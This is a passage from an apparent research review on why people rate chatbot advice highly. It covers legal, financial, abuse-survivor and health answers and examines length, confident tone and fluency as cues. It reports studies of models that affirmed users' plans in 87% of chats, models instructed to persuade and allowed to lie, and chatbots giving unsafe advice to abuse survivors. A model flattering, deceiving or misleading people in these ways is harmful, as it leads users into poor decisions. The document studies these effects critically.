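ChatGPT had also begun three of its answers with words such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these words for the recognition test but not for the two rating experiments, so some participants may have thought a lawyer wrote those answers. This can hardly explain the whole preference, because the words would have had to raise each of the three answers' ratings by about 2.9 points in the first experiment and 1.6 in the second to account for the full gap.

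Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the preference may be partly deserved, but one of the printed examples gives reason for doubt. A homeowner's council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer said that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, and that limits on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might unknowingly give up a fence they were entitled to build.

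The examples also suggest a mundane reason for the preference. In all three printed pairs, ChatGPT recommended getting legal help, but only one of the lawyers' answers did. The lawyer's answer about the dog discusses whether a spoken promise can change a lease, but never tells the tenant what to do. It is easier to feel confident about asking a solicitor than about acting on a discussion of property law, because it's unclear what the latter would involve. Three pairs out of 18 can't show how common this was, but a question about acting on advice will favour answers that recommend easy actions.

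ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so length cannot explain the preference. They were also harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on Lix, a formula based on sentence length and the share of long words, but Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken complexity for quality. Confident tone is another possible explanation, though the researchers did not measure it in these answers. They point out that lawyers tend to hedge, partly because clients can sue them, while language models often sound too sure.

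### A likeable financial adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people discuss investments with a language model in a laboratory. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious investor who wanted regular dividends. The model first asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed several companies with the participant, one at a time. Afterwards the participant rated each stock, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with a financial expert's. The expert gave each stock one point for each of the investor's three preferences it met.

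Some participants compared two personas that the researchers created by instructing the model. One was extroverted, agreeable and open, but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and the other had the opposite traits. These participants preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and reported more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice.

The rise in satisfaction may understate how much the persona inflated ratings, because the advice got worse. If participants lowered their ratings at all for the worse advice, the persona must have raised them by more than the observed increase.

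The persona combines several traits, however, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of warmth. An adviser low in conscientiousness may also explain less, or give simpler explanations. The researchers judged the advice by the choices participants made after receiving it, so a cheerful adviser might have given equally good information but made people less careful. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary investor, and the expert's scores measure whether a stock suited that investor, not whether it made money.

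The advice had the most effect when the model had identified the investor's preferences correctly. When it had not, the advice had little effect or even steered participants towards unsuitable stocks. Clients may struggle to recognise bad advice when a pleasant conversation addresses the wrong goals, especially if they were already unsure of their goals.

### Good advice first, bad advice later

A person's opinion of an adviser can also depend on the order in which they hear good and bad advice. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* with 1,274 Australians and human advisers played by actors. Each participant watched the same two advisers give opposite recommendations on four topics: paying off debt, diversifying investments, index fund fees and combining retirement accounts. On each topic, one recommendation was right, and the participant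 chose which to follow. Each correct choice earned an entry in a draw for 50 Australian dollars.

The actors playing the advisers all delivered a given recommendation in exactly the same words, in similar clothes and in the same kind of office. The researchers varied the advisers' age, gender and whether they had a professional credential. They also varied which adviser was right on which topic, so an adviser might start with two good recommendations and end with two bad ones, or the other way round.

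*Are We Able to Judge Financial Advisers?*, a summary of the results from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, says that participants generally had a good sense of when the advice was good. But they more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad, according to *First Impressions Matter*, the version published in 2018. An adviser could therefore gain trust by being right about an easy topic and keep it when wrong about a hard one. When the quality of the advice was unclear, participants relied on credentials.

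Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, cautioned in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that the experiment shows such manipulation is possible, not that advisers practise it. A chatbot could produce the same sequence without a strategy, because it is more reliable on the easy questions that people can check.

In a follow-up study, *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (2018), Agnew and colleagues modelled how first impressions change what clients will pay an adviser. In their experiment with 2,003 participants, first impressions were reinforced by confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Someone who can't tell whether a recommendation is good should leave their opinion of the adviser unchanged, but people prone to confirmation bias count the unclear recommendation in favour of what they already thought. Those most likely to pay a poor adviser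 were younger, more trusting, more impulsive and less skilled with money and numbers.

Australia's financial regulator found a similar gap between trust and the quality of advice outside the laboratory. In its 2012 field study, cited by Agnew and colleagues, consumers reported on real meetings with financial advisers. Over 80% trusted their adviser, but by objective ratings only 5% received good advice.

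### Answers for survivors of abuse

Following wrong advice can also put someone in danger. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied chatbot answers for people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass them. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two tools made for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee.

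Two expert researchers judged 268 answers and found 86% of them lacking in accuracy, completeness or safety. In 21 cases, for example, the models recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or harassment, but a VPN hides a user's internet address and doesn't stop any of these.

The researchers then asked 114 survivors to rate five answers each on how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult that would be. Aimee's answers received the highest confidence ratings, averaging 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the lowest difficulty ratings. The experts had found Aimee's answers unsafe more often than those of any other model, in 74% of cases compared with 54% for GPT-4o.

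Prakash and colleagues compared the survivors' ratings of answers that the experts considered perfect with their ratings of the rest, and found no significant difference. They did not report a correlation between the expert and survivor ratings. The experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The survivors also agreed poorly with each other about the same answers, which makes any link with expert opinion harder to detect.

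Equal confidence in perfect and imperfect answers isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A complete answer in this field warns that changing a password or buying a new phone may provoke the abuser, and a reader who takes the warning seriously should hesitate. The survivors raised the fear of escalation 72 times in their comments, and the experts' most common safety criticisms included the absence of this warning. One survivor wrote that getting her own phone plan would be hard while her spouse paid the bills and might start an argument, which no expert could know from the answer alone.

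### Stated willingness, paid choices and real conduct

Her comment shows why a rating is only indirect evidence of what someone will do. Researchers have several ways to study whether people act on advice, each with different weaknesses.

Stated willingness to act on advice, as in the legal experiments, is the easiest to measure. Researchers can ask about evictions and spyware without putting anyone at risk, and can compare many answers quickly. But answering 8 instead of 5 has no consequences for the participant, and people often misjudge what they would do in a situation they have never faced.

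In an incentivised choice, the decision affects how much money the participant or someone else receives. Agnew's participants, for instance, had a reason to look for the correct recommendation, which makes careless answers less likely. But the sums are usually small, and the researchers decide which options exist, whereas a person with a real legal problem can also ask a friend, wait or do nothing.

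What people actually do is affected by all of that, as well as by lack of money, fear and forgetfulness. It is the best evidence of what happens after people receive advice, but difficult to interpret. Someone who buys a fund after a chatbot recommends it might have bought it anyway, and the fund's later price is a poor test of whether the recommendation was sensible. Even in the regulator's field study, the 80% figure measures trust, not how many people went on to invest as advised.

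### Better ratings, similar donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured both ratings and an incentivised choice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who chatted whether their adviser was a person or an AI. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

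| | ChatGPT | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Quality of advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The gaps in trustworthiness and quality were both large, at about 0.9 standard deviations, but the donations did not differ significantly. This does not establish that high ratings fail to lead to action, because ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended almost the same thing. When they named an amount, it averaged £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for the humans, so the two groups would have given about the same even if every participant had followed the advice exactly.

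The comparison with people who received no advice is only slightly more informative. If everyone had followed ChatGPT's average suggestion, donations would have risen by about £6, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. ChatGPT also named an amount in only 64% of its conversations. A rough calculation from the reported test gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in donations from about £10 less than the no-advice group to £1 more, so the advice may also have moderately reduced donations.

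The advice was weak partly because ChatGPT adapted to the person asking. It affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the decision without a conversation, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats, participants who followed its advice were often doing what they had already intended, and participants' initial plans strongly predicted their final donations.

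ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons, so the higher ratings may reflect useful content as well as surface cues. Because there is no correct amount to give to charity, the experiment doesn't test whether people follow wrong advice.

### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-option questions with verified answers, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

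The first three experiments used students and GPT-4.5. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each discussion, while the 128 in the second did not. In both, the fifth question was one the students had been unsure about, and the adviser was right about it half the time. The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive this feedback or not. Its students were much harder to persuade on the fifth question, because they had answered it correctly with 95% confidence on average and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched answers after a conversation.

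| Fifth question | Adviser's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Student unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student sure and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students' trust in the adviser began high. With feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, although 61% of unsure students still switched after seeing it fail four times. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it (the 38% and 48% in the last column do not differ significantly).

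The second experiment also found that students rated the two advisers differently but followed them equally often. Asked afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, students gave an average of 3.0 to the one that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong. If researchers had collected only the ratings, they would have overestimated how well these students protected themselves from bad advice.

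A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with 263 decision-makers from the general US population. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with humans in 65%. They also rated GPT-5 as more reliable and likeable, so the better-rated adviser had more influence here. The difference from the donation experiment makes sense because these advisers argued for assigned answers instead of adapting to what the participant wanted.

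These choices were not incentivised in the way the donations were. Participants received course credit or an hourly wage, so a wrong answer had little consequence for them, and they might be more careful with their own savings. The researchers had also told the models to persuade and allowed them to lie, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually unintended. Participants were more likely to switch when the adviser's opening message contained flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

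Legal and financial advice, like other credence goods, rarely comes with the quick feedback that protected the students. A person's own knowledge can help, mostly when they are already sure of it. Across the four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in the answer a language model argued against, the models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was only about one point.

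## Length and the appearance of thoroughness

Length is the easiest of the four cues to measure, but it is harder to tell why longer answers get higher ratings. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. The extra words could have raised ChatGPT's ratings in several ways.

The short, correct answer about the four-day cold says that antibiotics do not work on viruses. A writer could usefully lengthen it by adding that anyone who has trouble breathing should see a doctor the same day. The writer could instead add, "I have read everything you wrote about your symptoms very carefully," which suggests effort and care but contains no advice. Or the writer could explain that a cold is a viral illness, that viruses are not bacteria and that antibiotics act on bacteria. This explanation makes the answer look more thorough, but it repeats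 the original point in more words.

Only the warning about breathing improves the advice. Points for apparent effort or thoroughness inflate the rating, even when the effort is real. Readers may take length as a sign of effort, even though a language model can write 200 words in seconds. The students who coded the Reddit answers for Ruben and colleagues thought the physicians sounded more hurried. They also found more signs of personal attention and listening in the chatbot's answers (2.41 against 1.56 on a 3-point scale). A 17-word answer will probably seem hurried whatever its content.

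*Empathy AI in healthcare* recommends that health chatbots give thorough responses, because length predicted how compassionate raters found an answer. It adds that answers were more likely to score well if they were longer and addressed several aspects of the situation. This leaves open whether raters rewarded the length or the coverage, and padding an answer would raise its score only if they rewarded the length.

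### More arguments or better arguments

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, varied the number of arguments separately from their quality. As in their 1981 experiment with Goldman, students considered a proposal for a graduation exam that would start either the next year or in ten years. The message contained three or nine arguments, either strong or weak. According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), the researchers used a pilot test to choose strong and weak arguments that were about equally easy to understand.

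When the exam was ten years away, students agreed more with nine arguments than with three, regardless of the arguments' quality. When it was a year away, the number alone did not matter. Additional arguments made the message more persuasive if they were strong and less persuasive if they were weak. Padding can therefore backfire with readers who are willing and able to judge it, but worried patients are often unable to, even though they are willing.

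Petty and Cacioppo's "strong" arguments were the ones that convinced students in the pilot test, and they may not be correct. Many later experiments have used the same material, according to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), so the experiments provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Other tests of the number of arguments have had mixed results. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three, and made some students feel involved by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect on any measure. Because the arguments were of moderate quality, the gain from strong arguments and the loss from weak ones may have cancelled out for involved students. That would not explain why the number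 didn't affect uninvolved students either.

Chaiken found that only involved students responded to the number of arguments, which is nearly the opposite of the 1984 result. In her second experiment, students read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. Uninvolved students changed their opinions more after the likable speaker's single argument, and involved students changed theirs slightly more after the five. Perhaps uninvolved readers use whichever cue they notice first, and the speaker's personality was more noticeable in her materials than the number of arguments. A chatbot's answer is often both long and likable, so a reader doesn't have to choose between the two cues.

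### The same arguments in twice the words

Nine arguments also contain more content than three, so these experiments don't isolate length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to doing so. They used three arguments throughout and wrote each in a long version, averaging about 160 words, and a short version, averaging about 77. The long versions were more detailed but gave essentially the same information, and readers in a pretest found both versions about equally strong and easy to understand.

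The researchers asked 120 psychology students in Milwaukee to list what they knew about environmental preservation and what they had done about it. One to two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against strong environmental protection. His arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with sources such as the opinions of a friend's father. The table shows the results for long and short versions, averaged over strong and weak arguments. Both scales ran from 1 to 15.

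| Items the student had listed | Agreement, long | Agreement, short | Speaker's expertise, long | Speaker's expertise, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 7 or more | 3.5 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 8.2 |

The longer text raised agreement by 1.5 points among the students who knew least about the topic, and hardly at all among the others. Strong arguments persuaded the least knowledgeable students no more than weak ones did. Both results fit the idea that people who cannot judge an argument judge its length instead. But the study was small, with 8 to 14 students for each combination of knowledge, quality and length, and the difference between the three groups' responses to length was not statistically significant.

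Students also rated the speaker as slightly more expert when he used more words (p = .05), but they did not rate his message as more valid. In the table, the effect on perceived expertise is largest among the students who knew most, and they were not persuaded. The difference between the groups was not reliable, so the pattern may be chance. If it is real, a knowledgeable rater could judge a long answer to be more expert without being convinced by it.

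### Reasons that add no information

A text can also seem better reasoned than it is because it has the form of an explanation. The best-known experiment on this is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave either no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

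| Reason | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason. The empty reason had no effect when the favour was large, which the researchers took as a sign that people had started to think about what they heard.

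Langer and colleagues also mailed a pointless questionnaire to physicians and to people from the Manhattan telephone directory. The accompanying letter made either a request or a demand, and was either signed or unsigned. They expected signed requests and unsigned demands to seem more normal. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with these normal-seeming letters and 32% of the others. The people from the directory showed no such preference, returning 20% with the normal-seeming letters and 37% with the others. The researchers had predicted this difference because they assumed physicians had more experience with such letters. Education and experience may therefore make people more responsive to familiar forms, although the groups were small.

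Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that the copying-machine experiment, which popular accounts often present as proof that any reason will do, showed this only for small favours. The researchers tried each version of the small request on just 15 or 16 people. When Gelman combined small and large favours, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason's advantage of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. For small favours alone, the advantage is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but researchers who can make many such comparisons will often find one that looks significant. Another weakness is that the man who ran half the sessions knew the hypothesis.

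Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with other reasons and did not get the same result. In her first study, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also did not reproduce the original finding. However, she had changed the wording and conditions, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

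For chatbot advice, this is weak evidence that empty explanations work, and at most it applies when little is at stake. But someone who scores answers in an online survey has little at stake, and may accept an empty explanation that a patient about to take a pill would question. Ratings would then exaggerate how convincing the explanation is in practice. The copying-machine experiment didn't test this difference.

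### Longer explanations from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues directly tested the effect of length, using text from language models. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in fields such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

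The researchers also measured each model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose from A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants did not see these numbers.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The AUC values in the table measure how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

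| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. On the exam questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, well below what they would score on a typical set.

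The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and the stated certainty of the answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third format had no explanation, only the answer and a statement of certainty, about nine words together. The researchers combined each of these three formats with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", which made nine versions. Each participant saw any given question in only one version.

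Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right. The evidence is strong both that long explanations raised confidence more than short ones (Bayes factor of 25) and that short ones raised it more than none (Bayes factor over 100). But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data are about four times as likely if there is no true difference as if there is one.

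Long explanations can raise a reader's confidence without helping the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader gives a correct answer a 65% chance of being right and a wrong answer 60%, and long explanations raise these estimates to 75% and 70%. The AUC stays the same because the answers are still ranked in the same order, but the reader is now more confident in the wrong answer than before.

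The long explanations in this experiment also gave more reasons and details, so content was not held constant. Some of that material may have helped people understand the subject, but it did not help them judge whether the answer was correct, which was their task, so their added confidence looks inflated. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a sign of accuracy. They cite a study of peer review by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information. Readers of peer reviews are usually researchers, so expertise may not prevent this effect.

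### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated certainty strongly affected participants' confidence in an answer, which was higher after "I am somewhat sure" than after "I am not sure", and higher still after "I am sure". The Bayes factor exceeded 100 for each step with each of the three models. The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to whether the answer was right, so the phrases gave no indication of correctness. That probably lowered the AUC for every length, so the AUC of 0.54 for long explanations does not show that they were worse than the default explanations in the first experiment.

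Wording can become a useful guide if it follows the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a simple rule, in which p is the model's confidence and θ₁ and θ₂ are two thresholds:

- "I am not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "I am sure" if p > θ₂

With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, an answer with a confidence of 0.3 would begin "I am not sure". The researchers tested this rule on existing ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those for explanations whose wording happened to fit it. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with the default explanations. Participants also distinguished right from wrong answers better, with Bayes factors above 100 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and of 6.5 for PaLM 2. The researchers chose the thresholds to work well on these same data, which can make a rule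 look better than it is, but they report that other thresholds gave similar results.

The improvement did not lead to better decisions. In the exam experiments, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise their accuracy, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. A patient who learns that a chatbot is unsure can still ask a doctor, however.

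People who thought they knew a subject were not reliably better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest.

These were exam and trivia questions with one verified answer, not requests for personal advice, and nobody had to live with the consequences of a mistake. Extra words can also be more useful in health advice, where they might cover a drug interaction or when to seek help. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended answers.

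### Word counts in answers about cancer

One study suggests that length also matters in ratings of health answers, but explains only a small part of them. In *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), 45 current and former cancer patients rated the empathy of answers to cancer questions from 1 to 5. The answers came from physicians and two versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers also tested the newer version with a prompt telling it to identify the patient's emotion before answering.

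For each source, Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate the difference in rating associated with each additional word. For the older version of Claude, the estimate was 0.0051 points per word. The table gives the estimates per 100 additional words. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that word count accounts for.

| | Average empathy | Average words | Points per 100 extra words (95% interval) | R² |
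|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.01 | 100 | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) | 0.01 |
| Claude V1 | 3.35 | 192 | 0.51 (0.24 to 0.78) | 0.13 |
| Claude V2 | 3.72 | 152 | 0.21 (−0.18 to 0.61) | 0.01 |
| Claude V2, emotion prompt | 4.11 | 187 | 0.69 (0.08 to 1.30) | 0.05 |

Half a point per 100 words is a substantial difference on a 5-point scale. But even for Claude V1, word count explains only 13% of the variation between answers, and for physicians it explains almost none.

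Length also accounts for only part of the 1.34-point gap between Claude V1 and the physicians. Claude V1's answers were about 93 words longer. If each extra word raised the rating by 0.0051 points, the slope in the Claude V1 regression, the added length would explain 93 × 0.0051 = 0.47 points, or about a third of the gap. With the physicians' slope, it would explain 0.06 points, or about 4%.

The newer version of Claude gave answers 40 words shorter than the older version's. At the older version's slope of score against length, its average should have been 0.2 points lower, but it was 0.37 points higher. The emotion prompt then raised the average by another 0.39 points and the length by 34 words, even though it asked for no more than 100 words, a limit the model evidently didn't follow. At the slope for those answers, 34 words correspond to about 0.24 points, so something other than length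 probably contributed.

The physicians' answers varied more in length than Claude V1's. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a standard deviation of about 130 words for the physicians and about 45 for Claude V1, so a lack of variation doesn't by itself explain the physicians' flat slope. But a few very long physician answers could strongly influence the slope. If going from 20 to 80 words helps a lot and going from 300 to 360 doesn't, a straight line through all the answers will understate the gain at the short end.

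None of these slopes directly measures rating inflation, because a longer answer may contain more sympathy or more useful information, and the regressions controlled for neither. The participants rated empathy rather than correctness. They were also not typical of patients in general, since 33 of the 45 were men and 32 were at least 65.

### When fewer words do better

A chatbot's answer can be rated as highly as an expert's without being longer. ChatGPT's legal answers were shorter than the lawyers' in the study by Schneiders and colleagues, and GPT-3's medical answers were about as long as the doctors' in the study by Shekar and colleagues. In both studies, people rated the chatbot's answers at least as highly as the experts'.

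Long answers also take more effort to read. The caregivers surveyed by Huang and colleagues complained most often that answers were too long, although nearly as many comments asked for more detail.

Ratings may therefore rise with length up to a point and then fall, and the length people rate highest probably depends on the question. A short reply to a frightening diagnosis can seem careless, while a long reply about whether to take a tablet with food is a nuisance. A study that averages over both kinds of question could find no effect of length even if length strongly affected ratings for each kind.

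None of these studies changed only the length of health, legal or financial advice. Researchers could do this by taking long chatbot answers, some correct and some wrong, and cutting the repetition while keeping every recommendation, reason and warning. This would be more natural than padding short answers. Experts would check that nothing useful had been lost, and each lay rater would see one version. If the longer versions scored higher, the repetition would have inflated their ratings. Including wrong answers would also let researchers test whether the extra words raise ratings of bad advice more than ratings of good advice, which can't be determined from Steyvers's confidence ratings or Chen's word counts.

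## Fluency and the feeling of understanding

A long text can still be easy to read. Few readers of the wrong answer about the four-day cold would have to reread a sentence. This feeling of ease, called processing fluency, can raise a rating when readers take it as a sign of something else.

Fluency affects judgement in three steps. First, a text is easy to process, perhaps because the print is clear, the words are common or the reader has met the claim before. Next, the reader notices the ease, usually as a vague sense that the text is right, without thinking about the print or the words. Then the reader credits the ease to whatever they are judging, taking it as a sign of truth in a statement or of ability in an author. In a 2009 review, Alter and Oppenheimer argued that ease affects judgements in much the same way whatever its source.

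It is often sensible to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Reviewers of a study on repeated statements point out in its *Peer Review File* that fluency is a valid sign of many things that go with truth, such as coherence and agreement with what one already knows. But people are bad at telling why a statement feels easy to process, and may judge it truer because the font is readable.

The last step fails when the reader has another explanation for why a text is easy or hard to read. A reader who sees that a page is faint because the printer was low on ink can blame the printer instead of the author. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) found that people with such an obvious explanation overcorrected and became biased in the opposite direction. People can also learn to interpret ease differently. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach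 (2007) taught participants that easily processed statements tended to be false, and they then judged such statements less true.

Chatbot users can also attribute an answer's smoothness to its source, since a language model writes smoothly whether or not it is right. Users who keep this in mind might discount the smoothness, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

### Clear print and repeated claims

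*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the founding experiment on print. In it, 229 students judged whether 32 statements about where cities are, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. According to the abstract, some statements appeared on a white screen in easy-to-see blue or red, and others in harder-to-see green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the harder-to-see statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, around 0.13 standard deviations.

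The effect of easy-to-read text on judgements of truth may be smaller still. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies based on a related 2008 experiment, in which statements seemed truer when the text suddenly switched from hard to easy to read. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which confirmed that they were easier to read, but neither the contrast nor the switch changed judgements of truth. When they combined their data with published studies, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought. A chatbot's clean typeface is therefore unlikely to raise its ratings much.

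Repetition has a larger and better established effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which people judged statements, such as the false "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", in three sessions, each two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

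*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Ye and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated that repeating a statement raises how true it seems by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. Many of the original papers left out figures needed for the calculation, so Ye and colleagues filled them in, but other methods of doing this gave similar estimates, from 0.35 to 0.44.

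Repetition can make a statement more believable, and the usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process. A newer explanation, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in the statement, so they seem to fit together better. The two are compatible, and both imply that exposure can make a health myth more believable. For example, someone who has often heard that antibiotics clear up a stubborn cold will find that false claim familiar.

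Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted among people who had the relevant knowledge and among people paid to be accurate. Asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first see it seems to reduce the effect, but that is unlikely to happen when they pick up a myth in passing.

The effect is also larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when every statement is a repeat, which suggests that ease matters most when it contrasts with something harder. Something similar may happen when raters compare chatbots with physicians. A rater who has just read a clipped reply from a doctor may be struck by how smoothly the chatbot's answer reads, while a regular user, who sees only smooth answers, may hardly notice. Comparative studies would then overstate the effect of fluency in everyday use.

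### Needlessly long words

Wording matters more for chatbot advice than colour does. Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford students, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect.

For his first experiment, Oppenheimer took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. He combined the two answers into a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance).

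This method can produce clumsy sentences, which would deserve a lower rating. The second experiment therefore used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, one plainer than the other. The third replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. If mechanical replacement makes a text worse, the simplified abstract should also have been rated lower.

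| Text | Number of students | What they rated | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application essays | 71 | Admission (−7 to 7) | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, author named | 39 in both Descartes groups | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, author not named | | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Dissertation abstract | 85 | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 4.26 |

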